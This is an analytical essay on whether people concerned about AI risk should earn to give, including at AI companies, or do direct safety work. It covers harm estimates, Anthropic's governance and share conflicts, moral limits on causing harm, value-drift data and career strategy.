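| Easily replaced worker in a large industry | 20,000 | 1 | 0.9 | $540m | $2,700 |
| Average worker | 6,000 | 1 | 0.5 | $540m | $45,000 |
| Average worker, if time is worth more | 6,000 | 1 | 0.5 | $5bn | $417,000 |
| Exceptional researcher | 2,000 | 5 | 0.2 | $5bn | $10m |

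The largest estimate is about 3,700 times the smallest. *S* is especially uncertain. An extra year would also help governments, universities and the companies' own safety teams, none of which depend on those six funders. An additional dollar usually does less good than the average one, so replacing a lost year could cost much more than $540 million. But people might waste the extra year. The formula also overstates the harm by attributing all progress to workers, when much of it comes from more computing power.

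If the software engineer's commercial job were at an AI company and *H* were $45,000, earning to give would be worth $300,000 − $45,000 = $255,000 a year, slightly more than the nonprofit job's $250,000. A small change in one guess reverses the result. If 40% of her contribution would have happened anyway instead of 50%, *H* would rise to $54,000 and earning to give would be worth $246,000, less than the nonprofit job.

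She could also look for work that speeds up AI less. If a job at an accounting software company would let her donate an extra $260,000 and do no harm, it is better than either of the other two. The AI company's higher pay justifies working there only if the extra donations do enough good to outweigh the extra harm, and for an experienced machine-learning researcher both the donations and the harm could be large.

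The calculation shows that a donor who gives $20,000 a year and works to make frontier models more capable is relying on favourable guesses, while someone who gives $1 million and does routine work has a much better case. It does not settle whether the engineer should work at an AI company.

### Can a careful company reduce the risk?

*H* could also be negative if the employer makes AI safer by being at the frontier. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders did not take safety seriously enough. A spokesperson told Nolan that Anthropic wants a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety as well as on their products.

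There is some evidence that this can work. Anthropic published a policy in 2023 on the safety measures that more capable models would require, and 80,000 Hours thinks it influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones. A company with advanced models can also study dangers that outsiders can't, or use the models for safety research.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving and now works at Anthropic, defends working there by arguing that too many of its rivals don't want to slow down. He told Wiblin that if Anthropic left the race, these rivals would welcome their better chance of winning and find it easier to recruit. If he is right, a careful company that stops would lose its influence and delay AI development only a little.

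His argument is about what happens when a whole company stops, so it doesn't show that an extra engineer there makes the world safer. If Anthropic moves faster, it may push its rivals to hurry, and its discoveries may leak to them. It may also take staff, chips and investment away from them, which would slow them down. 80,000 Hours mentions both possibilities without deciding which effect is larger.

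The argument also depends on the company being unusually careful, and some people who once supported Anthropic no longer think it is. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". On the day Anthropic listed on the stock market, more than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters, including Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the company in September over safety concerns.

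Commercial pressure can make even a careful company less careful. In NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), legal experts said that concern for the share price could affect decisions such as whether to delay a risky model. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint four of Anthropic's seven directors, which should help the company resist such pressure. But the seven co-founders can dissolve the trust if they all agree and a majority of voting shareholders support them.

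80,000 Hours recommends avoiding jobs that mainly help an AI company succeed unless the applicant trusts its leadership enough to "feel awesome" about it. A donor who takes such a job while believing the company is dangerous fails this test.

### Harm for the sake of a greater good

Even if the donations do more good than the job does harm, taking the job might still be wrong. Most people think it would be wrong for a surgeon to kill one healthy person and use their organs to save five others. Consequentialists, who judge actions only by their results, usually oppose this in practice too, because it would destroy trust in doctors.

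Many other philosophers distinguish harm that someone intends from harm that they merely foresee. A discussion published by the Petrie-Flom Center at Harvard Law School (2013) applies this distinction to earning to give. It compares a corporate lawyer whose work does new harm to a pilot who bombs a military target, knowing that civilians will die. Neither wants the harm, and both are pursuing a greater good. But it seems wrong to cause 100 civilian deaths to save 101 people. On this view, causing harm counts for more than doing an equal amount of good, so the good has to be considerably larger to justify the harm.

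People disagree about how much larger the benefits must be. 80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job* gives a rough impression of the literature, in which many people think benefits 100 times the harm can justify causing it. More consequentialist thinkers might accept 10 times, while those who put more weight on moral rules might want over 1,000 times. If the harm is an unintended side effect, 2 to 5 times might be enough. These ratios assume that people know the size of the benefits and harms, so people who are uncertain should be more cautious.

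The article applies these ideas to someone who earns $200,000 in finance and gives $50,000 to the Against Malaria Foundation. 80,000 Hours estimates that the gift does as much good as giving $4 million to randomly chosen Americans. It also estimates that an average finance job does about $70,000 of harm a year, which is probably an overestimate. On these figures, the benefit is more than 50 times the harm.

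A donor at an AI company would struggle to reach such a ratio. The ratio in the finance example is large because the harm falls mostly on people in a rich country, while the money helps some of the world's poorest. A donor who adds to AI risk and then pays to reduce it has no such difference to exploit. The engineer's $300,000 of donations against $45,000 of harm is a ratio of less than 7.

For ratios between 1 and 100, 80,000 Hours recommends checking whether the harm is a means to the benefit, whether the people harmed consent, and whether the arrangement is exploitative or unjust. The danger from AI is probably a side effect, since the company would pay its engineers just as much if its models were safe. But the people at risk have not consented, whereas investors who lose money to a hedge fund chose to trade.

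A strict rule against putting people at risk without their consent would forbid too much, though. It would rule out all driving, because drivers put pedestrians at risk without asking them. Governments regulate driving and require insurance to compensate victims, but nobody could compensate the victims of a global catastrophe. The lack of consent is therefore a more serious objection to frontier AI work than to most other jobs that put people at risk.

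80,000 Hours concludes that people should almost always avoid seriously harmful careers, even when the benefits seem to outweigh the harm. One reason is that no moral theory is certain. In a survey it cites, only 24% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards consequentialism. People also tend to overestimate the benefits of their plans, particularly when they gain money or status from them. A harmful job can damage a movement's reputation, as FTX's collapse did, and can wear down a person's character or motivation. People can also often find a harmless job that pays nearly as well.

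The article allows exceptions in emergencies. Oskar Schindler ran munitions factories for the Nazis, but he used the money to protect 1,200 Jewish workers and deliberately ran the factories badly. Few AI employees are in a similar position, since most earn their pay and promotions by doing the work well.

*Legality as a Career Harm Assessment Heuristic* proposes starting with whether a job is legal when assessing its harm. One reader of the paper thought this rule more permissive than 80,000 Hours' approach. The rule works better for established industries, where lawmakers have had time to respond to the damage. It gives little guidance on frontier AI, because building the most capable models is legal almost everywhere and the worst possible harm has not happened yet.

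People who think that helping to build such systems is wrong in itself believe that donations can't justify it. 80,000 Hours accepts part of this view, writing that there is a strong common-sense case against doing work you believe is harmful, even if someone else would do it instead.

### Do shares make donors go easy on their employers?

Employees who own shares in an AI company have a financial reason to think well of it. NPR reports that Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion of its equity. That averages about $44 million each, or about $17 million if the total includes the co-founders' $140 billion. If delaying a model lowered the share price by 10%, the average employee would lose well over $1 million. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that in a dispute over safety, the founders and employees could "basically ally" against Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit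 Trust.

Critics expect the same interest to affect donations. Transformer quotes a prediction that donors from the AI industry will be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development. She has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund the group in order to serve Anthropic's interests. Karnofsky has argued for helping companies do more to reduce risk in ways "that don't slow them down". Critics see this as the kind of safety work a shareholder would prefer.

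Coefficient Giving's main donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, were early investors in Anthropic. They transferred their stake to a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. In September 2026, the blogger Kevin Bass claimed that the stake still compromised METR, which evaluates Anthropic's models and receives funding from Coefficient Giving.

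Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* reports his accusation without checking it. Moskovitz replied that the shares were entirely in his foundation, with "no personal benefit". Alexander Berger added that the shares had not gone to Coefficient Giving. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models for testing.

A donor who moves shares to a foundation can no longer get richer from them, but the foundation still has more to give away if the price rises. That is a weaker incentive than private profit, and it doesn't show that anyone changed a decision because of it. METR's findings at Anthropic were also not good publicity. According to 80,000 Hours, METR found no sign that AI's contribution to its own improvement was likely to slow down. But Anthropic redacted much of the report, so outsiders can't see everything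 METR found.

Employees don't always support their employer's interests. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) found that OpenAI staff made political donations that matched Anthropic's position rather than their own leadership's. This is good evidence that AI employees will spend money to oppose their bosses, but much weaker evidence that they will fund groups that want to stop every AI company, since Anthropic's political allies don't want that.

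Shares are only part of the explanation. People who join Anthropic usually believe already that a careful company can make AI safer. They would probably rather fund technical research than protests even if they owned no stock, just as someone who joins PauseAI would probably make the opposite choice. Selling the shares would remove the financial conflict but wouldn't change these beliefs, so groups that want to halt AI development will probably still need donors from outside the company.

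To guard against this bias, an employee can sell shares as early as the rules allow, or let an independent grantmaker who disagrees with their employer choose some of the grants. A donor who won't consider critics of the industry may also miss the projects that most need money. If those projects do 1.5 times as much good per dollar as the ones the donor would fund instead, giving them $100,000 would do as much good as giving the others $150,000.

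### Safety jobs at AI companies

People on safety teams at AI companies can do direct work and also make large donations. They study how models behave, test them for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft or write the rules for releasing them. 80,000 Hours thinks some of these jobs are among the best for reducing AI risk, because insiders can use stronger models, more computing power and information that nobody outside has.

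Suppose a safety researcher could earn $350,000 at a nonprofit or $600,000 at an AI company, and would give away half of her pay in either job. She could donate $125,000 more a year from the company job. That job is the better choice unless her work there, after subtracting any harm, is worth at least $125,000 a year less than her work at the nonprofit. If access to better models makes her research more valuable, the company job increases both her donations and the value of her research.

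Safety work can speed up AI too. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers, began as a way to make models do what people want, but it also made them much more useful and probably attracted more investment. 80,000 Hours guesses that a lot of this kind of research still reduces risk overall, but says experts disagree about which projects do. Protecting models from theft is a safer choice because it probably helps even at an irresponsible company.

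People who set out to do safety work at an AI company can also end up doing something else. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies encouraging applicants for safety jobs to apply for other roles. OpenAI publicly promised 20% of its computing power to a team working on the control of very advanced AI. Several senior staff left in 2024, reportedly in part because the team did not get that computing power, and OpenAI then closed the team.

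Employees may find it hard to speak about such problems. Until a public outcry in 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it. 80,000 Hours reported in 2026 that Google DeepMind had staff sign contracts that barred them for life from criticising Google. A former employee who still holds shares may also have trouble getting work at a government body or an independent evaluator. Even so, Jade Leung, who once led governance work at OpenAI, became chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute, as 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* points out.

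80,000 Hours advises people who join AI companies to keep friends outside them and be ready to quit. High pay makes quitting harder, especially when employees receive more shares the longer they stay. Giving away half of it can help, because someone who lives on the other half can more easily accept a nonprofit salary. But a donor may feel that she has to stay if a small charity has come to depend on the $200,000 she gives each year.

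## How long people stay on each path

People often expect to stay in a career for decades, then leave after a few years. The earlier comparisons assumed that the software engineer would keep donating, or keep her nonprofit job, for as long as she planned. If people tend to leave one path sooner, those comparisons overstate that path's value.

Attrition means leaving a path for any reason, including value drift, which is a change in someone's values or motivation that lowers their later altruistic effort. An engineer who stops donating because she no longer cares much about AI risk has drifted, but one who stops because she is burned out or caring for a sick parent may care as much as ever. People can also leave direct work for financial reasons. Researchers who had counted on grants from FTX lost their funding, and some people leave nonprofits because companies pay more. Kaufman has twice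 left earning to give for direct work, which is attrition from that path but not value drift.

It can be hard to tell these causes apart. *Concrete ways to reduce risks of value drift and lifestyle drift* (Meissner 2018) uses "lifestyle drift" for changes in a person's circumstances that make it harder to act on their values. Lifestyle drift can lead to value drift. For example, someone might move to a city where she knows nobody with similar aims, do less, and only later start to care less. A reader of *Empirical data on value drift*, a 2018 post by Joey Savoie of AIM, thought this was the usual order, because people tend to adjust their values to fit what they already do.

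### Why people leave

Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism asked about 20 people why heavily involved members leave the movement. His colleagues and other interviewees had recommended them as people who knew about retention. West (2021), in *Retention in EA—Part I*, reports the reasons they gave without prompting:

| Reason for leaving | Interviewees who mentioned it |
|---|---|
| They can't find a way to contribute | 11 |
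| Poor cultural fit, disagreement over causes or conflict with other people | 9 |
| A big life event made them step back, and they never returned | 7 |
| Burnout or poor mental health | 5 |

None of these reasons is simply a loss of altruism, and several interviewees said that people rarely leave for a single reason. But the interviewees were mostly explaining other people's decisions, and someone who has stopped caring may find it easier to tell former colleagues that she is tired or busy.

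For *Value drift in the effective altruism movement*, Jurczyk (2019) interviewed 18 members about their own experience. Most did not report significant drift. Those who did often blamed burnout, competing values or losing touch with the community. These interviews are more direct evidence than West's, but they probably missed many of the people who had drifted furthest.

People can also see drift where there is none. One of Savoie's readers wrote that after she had a baby, other effective altruists kept assuming she no longer wanted a high-impact career, while nobody asked the child's father whether he wanted to stay at home. She added that people in the movement often hear about opportunities informally, so a parent who seems to have lost interest may stop hearing about them and end up contributing less.

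### How many people leave

The best-known figures come from Savoie's list of 38 people he had met about five years earlier, during his first year in the movement. All had considered themselves effective altruists for at least six months and had acted on it, such as by signing a pledge or running a local group. He put 16 in a "50%" group and 22 in a "10%" group. The percentages were a rough measure of how much altruism shaped their lives, so someone working long hours for a charity could be in the 50% group without donating anything.

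After five years, nine of the 16 and eight of the 22 were still at about the same level. Most of the people he talked to had once been very confident that they would stay altruistic. Many had changed after finishing university, moving, marrying or having children.

Savoie relied on his memory and on people he had kept in touch with. He suspected this made the result too optimistic, because he tended to make friends with dedicated people and lose touch with those who left. The result also groups people who left with people who only did less. He said roughly three quarters of those who dropped out of the 50% group had moved to the 10% level, so only about two of the 16 had given up altogether.

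*More empirical data on value drift* (Todd, 2020) found much lower dropout rates among people with closer ties to the movement. Todd and his colleagues checked what had become of all 69 people on the attendance list of a 2014 retreat run by the Centre for Effective Altruism. They counted people as still involved if their involvement was at least equivalent to keeping a 10% pledge. After six years, about ten had dropped out. Only one of the 24 speakers and none of the 14 staff had done so, which means most of the dropouts were among the remaining 30 or so people, nearly a third of whom had left.

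Wildeford's *EA Survey 2018* uses survey data to study a broader group. About 1,500 people took the survey in 2014, but only 885 of the 2018 respondents said they had joined the movement by 2014, which suggests that about 60% stayed. The true figure could be lower, because some of those 885 may not have taken the 2014 survey, or higher, because people can stay involved and skip the survey. Wildeford also matched email addresses and found only 15% of the 2015 respondents in the 2018 survey, but this method misses people who changed their address or left it out.

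| Group | People | Years | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savoie's "50%" contacts | 16 | 5 | 44%, including those who only did less |
| Savoie's "10%" contacts | 22 | 5 | 64%, including those who only did less |
| 2014 retreat, staff | 14 | 6 | 0% |
| 2014 retreat, speakers | 24 | 6 | 4% |
| 2014 retreat, everyone | 69 | 6 | 14% |
| People who took the 2014 survey | about 1,500 | 4 | about 40% |

These rates are not unusual for a social movement. *Retention in EA—Part III*, from the same series as West's interviews, puts the five-year dropout rate at 14% to 26% for vegetarians and 15% to 51% for civil rights activists who signed up for Freedom Summer, the 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi.

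All the counts of how many effective altruists drop out predate the collapse of FTX. Savoie and Todd both noted that the movement had not yet been through a major scandal and that most members were too young to have families. Later dropout rates could be higher for both reasons.

None of the figures covers AI safety staff separately, and they might miss one of the most important kinds of departure, when a researcher leaves a safety nonprofit to make models more capable at an AI company, believing this will help. Todd said he would not count someone as having dropped out if they took another job in order to do good, unless the work seemed badly misguided, so this researcher might count as having stayed. To measure such moves, somebody would have to follow everyone who joined a nonprofit or training programme and record what work they did later, not just whether they still worked in AI.

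### Pledgers who stop reporting donations

Giving What We Can has the best data on donors, but it has to guess what happened to members who go silent. In 2014 it found that 1.7% of members left each year and another 4.7% stopped answering its messages. If only the 1.7% left each year, 92% of members would remain after five years. Giving What We Can estimated that 5.8% stopped donating each year, which counts most of the silent members as having stopped. Wildeford calculates that about 74% would remain after five years at that rate.

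In the 2023–2024 evaluation, Whitfield looked at how many people who had taken the 10% pledge recorded any donations. The pattern closely fits this formula, where *t* is the number of years since the pledge:

share recording donations = 27.8% + (31.6% × 0.52ᵗ)

The share of pledgers who record donations is 59% in the first year and 44% in the second. It falls to about 29% after five years, then barely changes. Those who keep recording donations give about $8,500 a year on average. If every pledger recorded that much each year for 35 years, each would record about $297,000 in total. Whitfield's model predicts $88,000 per pledger.

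Pledgers don't have to record their donations, and some say they still give but never get round to recording it. Whitfield's team surveyed pledgers with no recorded donations for 2023, and 28 of the 48 who replied said they had given. The team doubted that those who replied were typical, since people who had broken a pledge might not want to admit it. It then contacted 50 of those who had ignored the survey. Only six gave a figure, and all six had given nothing to highly effective charities that year. Two others thought they had given something but didn't say how much.

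Whitfield concluded that perhaps 5% of pledgers without records had donated, which would mean that only about 40% of all pledgers gave to highly effective charities in 2023. The six replies behind this estimate are very weak evidence. Even if they came from a random sample, up to 46% of pledgers without records could have been donating. Most respondents said they planned to give later or had lacked income that year, so some were pausing their giving rather than ending it.

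Estimates of how pledgers' giving changes over time have become more pessimistic as Giving What We Can has collected more data. Its 2020–2022 evaluation found that the average pledger's donations held steady, because those who kept giving gave more each year and made up for those who stopped. Whitfield found that average donations declined. In its 2025 evaluation, Giving What We Can reports that pledgers stop giving even faster than Whitfield found, although those who continue give more over time.

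### What leaving does to lifetime donations

Suppose a donor gives *G* dollars a year for up to *T* years, and each year after the first there is a chance *d* that she stops for good. Her expected total is:

expected donations = *G* × (1 − (1 − *d*)ᵀ) ÷ *d*

The table applies this to the engineer's extra $300,000 a year.

| Yearly chance of stopping | Over 30 years | Lost | Over 5 years | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
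| 0% | $9.0m | 0% | $1.50m | 0% |
| 2% | $6.8m | 24% | $1.44m | 4% |
| 5% | $4.7m | 48% | $1.36m | 10% |
| 10% | $2.9m | 68% | $1.23m | 18% |
| 15% | $2.0m | 78% | $1.11m | 26% |

Savoie's two groups together imply a rate of about 15% a year. Todd estimated that 20% of the movement's 2,000 most engaged people would leave or do less over five years, which is slightly more than 4% a year. For Giving What We Can members with no other involvement, he guessed 40%, or nearly 10% a year.

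Assuming a constant dropout rate probably overstates the losses late in a career, because people who have stayed for ten years are less likely to leave than newcomers. For the most engaged members, Todd guessed that 10% would leave in the first five years, 7% in the next five and 15% over the following 20. About 71% would then remain after 30 years, compared with 53% if 10% left in every five-year period.

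The last two columns of the table show why drift matters less to people who expect transformative AI soon, meaning AI powerful enough to reshape society. If it arrives in five years and later donations can't affect the risk, a 5% yearly chance of stopping reduces the engineer's useful donations by only 10%, compared with 48% over 30 years. If the date is uncertain, with a 10% chance each year that donations lose their power to affect the risk, the same 5% yearly chance of stopping reduces the expected value of 30 years of giving by 29%.

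Quitting still matters over a short horizon, because most of the drop among pledgers comes in the first few years. By Whitfield's formula, pledgers record 32% less in their first five years than they would if the first-year share held steady. Someone who thinks only the next five years matter therefore has more reason to worry about whether she will still be giving in two years than about how she will feel at 50.

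The chance of leaving also makes it riskier to delay direct work. Savoie gives the example of someone who plans to build skills for eight years before taking an altruistic job. If such people had a 5% chance of drifting each year, about a third would never take the job. Savoie recommends getting experience at a nonprofit instead, where the work does some good immediately.

### Does a lucrative workplace erode altruism?

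The columnist David Brooks made the best-known argument that people who earn to give are especially likely to drift. His 2013 *New York Times* column "The Way to Produce a Person" responded to a profile of Jason Trigg, a young programmer who worked in finance and donated much of his pay to fight malaria. Brooks argued that people gradually become like those they spend their days with. He thought that someone whose daily work has little to do with their deepest commitment will grow attached to the work and lose the commitment, becoming "more hedge fund, less malaria". He also thought it was dangerous for people to treat themselves mainly as a means of moving money to others.

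Peter Singer addressed this criticism in *The Most Good You Can Do* (2015), describing people who earned to give and still seemed committed and content. One was Matt Wage, a former student of his who joined a trading firm and gave away about half his income. In 2018, one of Savoie's readers believed Wage was still doing so.

In *Doing Good Better* (2015), MacAskill agreed that nobody should take a job that would destroy their altruistic motivation, but he thought the danger was often small. Donors who feel their motivation fading can move to a charity and bring useful experience with them. Friends on the same path and a public promise to donate can help them keep going. MacAskill also pointed to people who had earned to give for years without losing their values.

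The examples show that drift isn't inevitable, but they don't show how common it is, because people who quietly stop donating don't appear in books about generous donors. Moving to a charity is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because it works only if the donor notices the drift while she still cares enough to act. If Brooks is right, the donor might come to think her old plans were naive.

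MacAskill's point about friends has more support. When West asked his interviewees why people stay in the movement, 12 mentioned friends or community and only six mentioned moral motivation. But this also supports Brooks's view that people are strongly influenced by those around them. A trader who spends her evenings with other donors may be less likely to stop giving than one who knows no other donors.

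No study compares donors in finance or technology with equally committed donors in other jobs, so it isn't known how much the workplace itself affects whether people keep giving. Rethink Priorities found that the median person earning to give donated only 4.6% of their income, but this doesn't answer the question either, because some of them may have become less committed over time while others may never have given much.

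### Are direct workers safer from drift?

Direct workers usually have colleagues who share their aims, and they can carry on without making a new decision every year. A donor has to keep choosing to give away money she could spend on herself. Todd expected someone working at an effective altruism organisation to be more likely to stay than someone who intends to donate half their income but has no close friends in the movement. This fits the retreat data, in which 12 of the 14 staff were still working at effective altruism organisations six years later.

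Some of that difference comes from selection, because organisations tend to hire people who are already committed, and those people might have stuck with donating too. Fourteen people are also too few to rule out a substantial dropout rate. If each had a 15% chance of leaving over six years, there would still be a 10% chance that none would leave.

Direct workers face other risks. Someone who burns out at a small nonprofit, or falls out with its director, may lose her income and most of her friends at once. The nonprofit may also run out of money. A donor who loses her job can usually find another that pays well enough for her to keep giving. Not finding a way to contribute, the most common reason in West's interviews, is mainly a problem for people who want direct work, because almost anyone with spare income can donate.

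Direct workers can also drift while staying in the same job. A manager may begin to protect her organisation's reputation instead of asking whether its work is useful. Brooks's argument also applies to safety researchers at AI companies, since many of their colleagues want to build better products. The researchers may come to see fast progress as normal while still working on safety.

If direct workers do stay longer, the difference can change which path is better. Suppose the engineer has a 10% yearly chance of stopping her donations and would have a 5% yearly chance of leaving the nonprofit. These rates are invented. If she stops donating, assume she keeps the commercial job, so its $20,000 a year of harm continues. Over five years:

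Earning to give = ($300,000 × 4.10) − (5 × $20,000) ≈ $1.13 million

Direct work = $250,000 × 4.52 ≈ $1.13 million

Each multiplier is the number of years she can expect to stay on that path. If she were certain to stay on either path for all five years, earning to give would be worth $150,000 more. Over 30 years, at the same leaving rates, direct work is worth about $3.9 million and earning to give about $2.3 million. If the two rates were swapped, earning to give would be worth far more than direct work.

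### Commitment devices

A commitment device is something a person does now to make it harder to abandon a plan later. A public pledge is one of the simplest. Breaking it is embarrassing but usually has no legal consequences, and even the pledges of Anthropic's founders are not binding. The fall in recorded donations suggests that a pledge alone doesn't keep most people giving, though they might have given less without one.

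A trial period may help people keep giving. Giving What We Can lets people make a temporary pledge first, and those who go on to take the 10% pledge are much more likely to keep it than the average pledger. The trial may have made giving a habit, or people who would have dropped out later may have realized this during the trial. Either way, someone unsure about giving for life could try it for a year before choosing a career that depends on it.

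Donors can make a stronger commitment by giving money away before they can change their minds. Savoie suggests donating monthly or asking an employer to send part of each paycheck directly to charity. Donors can still cancel either arrangement, so only the money they have already given is secure.

Savoie recommends that donors who don't yet know where to give use a donor-advised fund rather than a savings account. A donor who loses her commitment to giving can spend her savings on "a fancier wedding or a bigger house", but she can't spend the money in the fund on herself. Suppose she invests $100,000 for ten years at a 7% return, and each year there is a 5% chance that she loses her commitment and keeps the money if she can. Her expected donation is about $118,000 from an ordinary account and about $197,000 from a donor-advised fund, before fees and taxes.

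The fund guarantees that the money goes to charity but not that it reduces AI risk. A donor who loses interest in the subject could recommend grants to her old university instead. To prevent this, she could give the money to a fund whose managers support only AI safety, but then she couldn't correct their mistakes or redirect an irrevocable gift if she found good reasons to change her mind.

Direct workers can't give away their future labour in the same way. Savoie suggests they gain skills and credentials that are harder to use outside altruistic work, such as a degree in development economics instead of general economics. He compares this to keeping only healthy food in the house. The advice is hard to follow in technical AI safety because the skills that make someone useful to a safety nonprofit often make them valuable to the companies building the most capable models.

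## Which people should choose which path

Two people who agree on every figure in the comparison can still be right to choose different paths, because they have different strengths and earning potential. The right choice also depends on who else would take the job.

### Comparative advantage and personal fit

Suppose Ruth and Daniel both want the only research post at a safety nonprofit. Ruth is the better researcher, and she could also earn much more in a commercial job. The value of the research is net of pay, and both would donate to the same nonprofit.

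| | Ruth | Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a year of research | $500,000 | $400,000 |
| Yearly donations from a commercial job | $300,000 | $50,000 |

If Ruth takes the post and Daniel earns to give, they contribute $550,000 a year between them. If they swap, they contribute $700,000, because the nonprofit loses $100,000 worth of research but gains $250,000 in donations.

Comparative advantage means being the person who gives up least by taking a role, even if someone else would be better at it. Daniel gives up $50,000 of donations to do the research, while Ruth would give up $300,000, so Daniel has the comparative advantage in research. The break-even formula gives the same answer. Ruth's value over replacement is $100,000, and Daniel would donate $50,000 if she displaced him. Ruth taking the post is therefore worth $150,000 a year, half of the $300,000 she could donate.

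This changes if the nonprofit has two posts to fill. If Ruth and Daniel both did research, their work would be worth $900,000 in total, so Ruth should earn to give only if she could donate more than $500,000.

Personal fit is how well a person would do in a particular job, compared with others who do it. Ruth has the better personal fit for research even though Daniel has the comparative advantage. She can learn about her own fit by trying the work, but to learn who has the comparative advantage, she also has to know what Daniel could do and earn.

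Comparative advantage is the better guide for people who can coordinate, such as friends founding a nonprofit or an employer choosing between two candidates who would both follow its advice. If Ruth is acting alone, she can't be sure that Daniel will take the post. If she turns it down and it stays empty, both of them earn to give and contribute only $350,000. Turning it down is better only if there is more than a 57% chance that Daniel takes it.

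Someone acting alone should therefore start with personal fit, then ask the employer about the runner-up before accepting an offer. 80,000 Hours's basic case for earning to give is that someone better suited to a high-earning job than to direct work may contribute more to the same cause by donating. *Thoughts on 80,000 Hours research* similarly advises readers to work out their own best career instead of looking for "the" best careers.

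Kaufman and his wife, Julia, ended up on different paths because different work suited them. In a 2023 question-and-answer session, *AMA earning to give*, she recalled agonising over whether to earn to give too. She couldn't think of a high-earning career she would be happy in, so she stayed in social work. Her skills later turned out to be much more useful for building the effective altruism community than she had expected.

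### How 80,000 Hours' advice changed

General career advice can't account for each reader's alternatives. If thousands of people hear that a field needs donors, too many may choose earning to give, and if they hear that it needs workers instead, too many may pursue the same few jobs. 80,000 Hours has had both problems with its advice.

In its early years, 80,000 Hours often introduced its ideas by comparing a donor with a charity worker. MacAskill wrote an article telling readers to work on Wall Street instead of for a charity. *Earning to give vs altruistic career choice revisited* quotes his example of a guide dog that costs $40,000 to train, when less than $25 can cure someone of trachoma, a disease that destroys sight. A donor can pick the better charity. Even then, 80,000 Hours advised some of the people who consulted it to earn to give and others not to.

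By July 2015 the organization 80,000 Hours wanted to correct the impression that it mainly promoted earning to give. It asked four of its team what share of altruistic graduates from good universities, if open to any career, should aim to earn to give in the long term, and they answered 10%, 15%, 15% and 20% (80,000 Hours, 2015). It admitted that it had once thought a large proportion should earn to give, and regretted not foreseeing how firmly the idea would stick in people's minds.

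Its reasons were mostly about money. Some donors could already pay several other people's salaries, and Good Ventures planned to spend most of its billions over the next 30 to 40 years. Major donors had also begun to fund research on AI risk.

80,000 Hours also argued from comparative advantage. Many people want to do good but will only consider a well-paid career that they enjoy. They can supply donations, so people who are willing to do anything should probably do something that fewer others will.

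80,000 Hours added caveats to this advice. It still liked well-paid first jobs, such as consulting, because they build skills and contacts and let people donate at the same time. It thought far too few altruistic people outside the movement considered earning to give. It also warned that the shortage of talent might be temporary, because people in small fields such as AI safety could start projects that needed much more money.

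A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that the share of people who should earn to give was closer to 50%, and possibly as high as 80%, based partly on how much funding each employee of an effective altruism organisation could put to use. Someone else later pointed out that only 10% of attendees at one effective altruism conference planned to earn to give in the long term, which was at the bottom of the range that 80,000 Hours staff had suggested. That figure is probably an underestimate, because someone focused on a demanding commercial career has less reason to attend a conference than someone looking for a job.

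Kaufman thinks the movement repeatedly reacted too late and then went too far. In the 2023 session, he said that getting a movement of that size to change is much easier than controlling the direction it takes. He said that encouraging people to earn to give was reasonable when important work was badly short of money. He thought the movement should have stopped focusing mainly on donations by 2015, but that it then played them down too much, especially while FTX's money was available. He was glad that earning to give returned as one of several main options after FTX collapsed.

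80,000 Hours decided in 2025 to focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the work people do. It thought AGI could plausibly arrive by 2030, and that most of the very best ways to have an impact through a career now involved making AGI's arrival go well. It added that not everyone who wants to maximise their impact should work on AI, and told readers to consider their own situation and fit.

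Benjamin Todd, co-founder of 80,000 Hours, published a rewritten edition of its career guide in May 2026. In 80,000 Hours' *Benjamin Todd on why we're updating our career advice*, he describes three scenarios, from AGI by 2029 to a plateau in AI progress lasting decades. He argues that not everyone needs to bet on the earliest date. A senior government official can influence policy this year, but a new graduate may do more good by first spending several years learning.

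80,000 Hours currently thinks that direct work on AI is usually best for people who can do it well, and that some of its readers should seriously consider earning to give. Funding has changed a lot, including for 80,000 Hours itself. In July 2026 Todd told the podcast SuperDataScience that the organisation was "fully funded" and that listeners shouldn't give to it.

### The chances of being hired

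Advice to do direct work is useful only to people who can get such a job. The number of jobs seems to be growing with the field's funding, though more slowly, because some of the money pays for computing power and higher salaries. Todd said in July 2026 that 80,000 Hours' job board had about a thousand postings, including some for work on other problems.

The number of applicants matters just as much, but employers rarely publish it. A junior post can attract hundreds of people. One person who wanted to prevent AI from causing suffering on a vast scale guessed that only the top 10% to 20% of candidates could get a job or grant from the few groups working on that problem. That guess doesn't give the odds for any particular vacancy.

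A person's chance of getting an offer rises with the number of jobs they apply for. If each application independently has a chance *c* of leading to an offer, the chance of at least one offer from *n* applications is 1 − (1 − *c*)ⁿ.

| Chance of an offer per application | After 5 applications | After 20 applications |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 33% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% |
| 10% | 41% | 88% |

The real chances are probably lower than these, because results aren't independent. Someone who lacks the research experience for one job probably lacks it for similar ones too.

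People with a low chance of getting a direct job still have good reason to apply, though not to resign before they have an offer. For the software engineer in the earlier example, the direct job was worth $70,000 a year more than her donations if the post would otherwise stay empty, or $210,000 over three years. If she has a 5% chance of getting such a job, an application is worth $10,500 on average. If applying takes 20 hours, that is $525 an hour, compared with about $150 in donations for each hour of her commercial job. If every application fails, she has lost some evenings but can keep donating.

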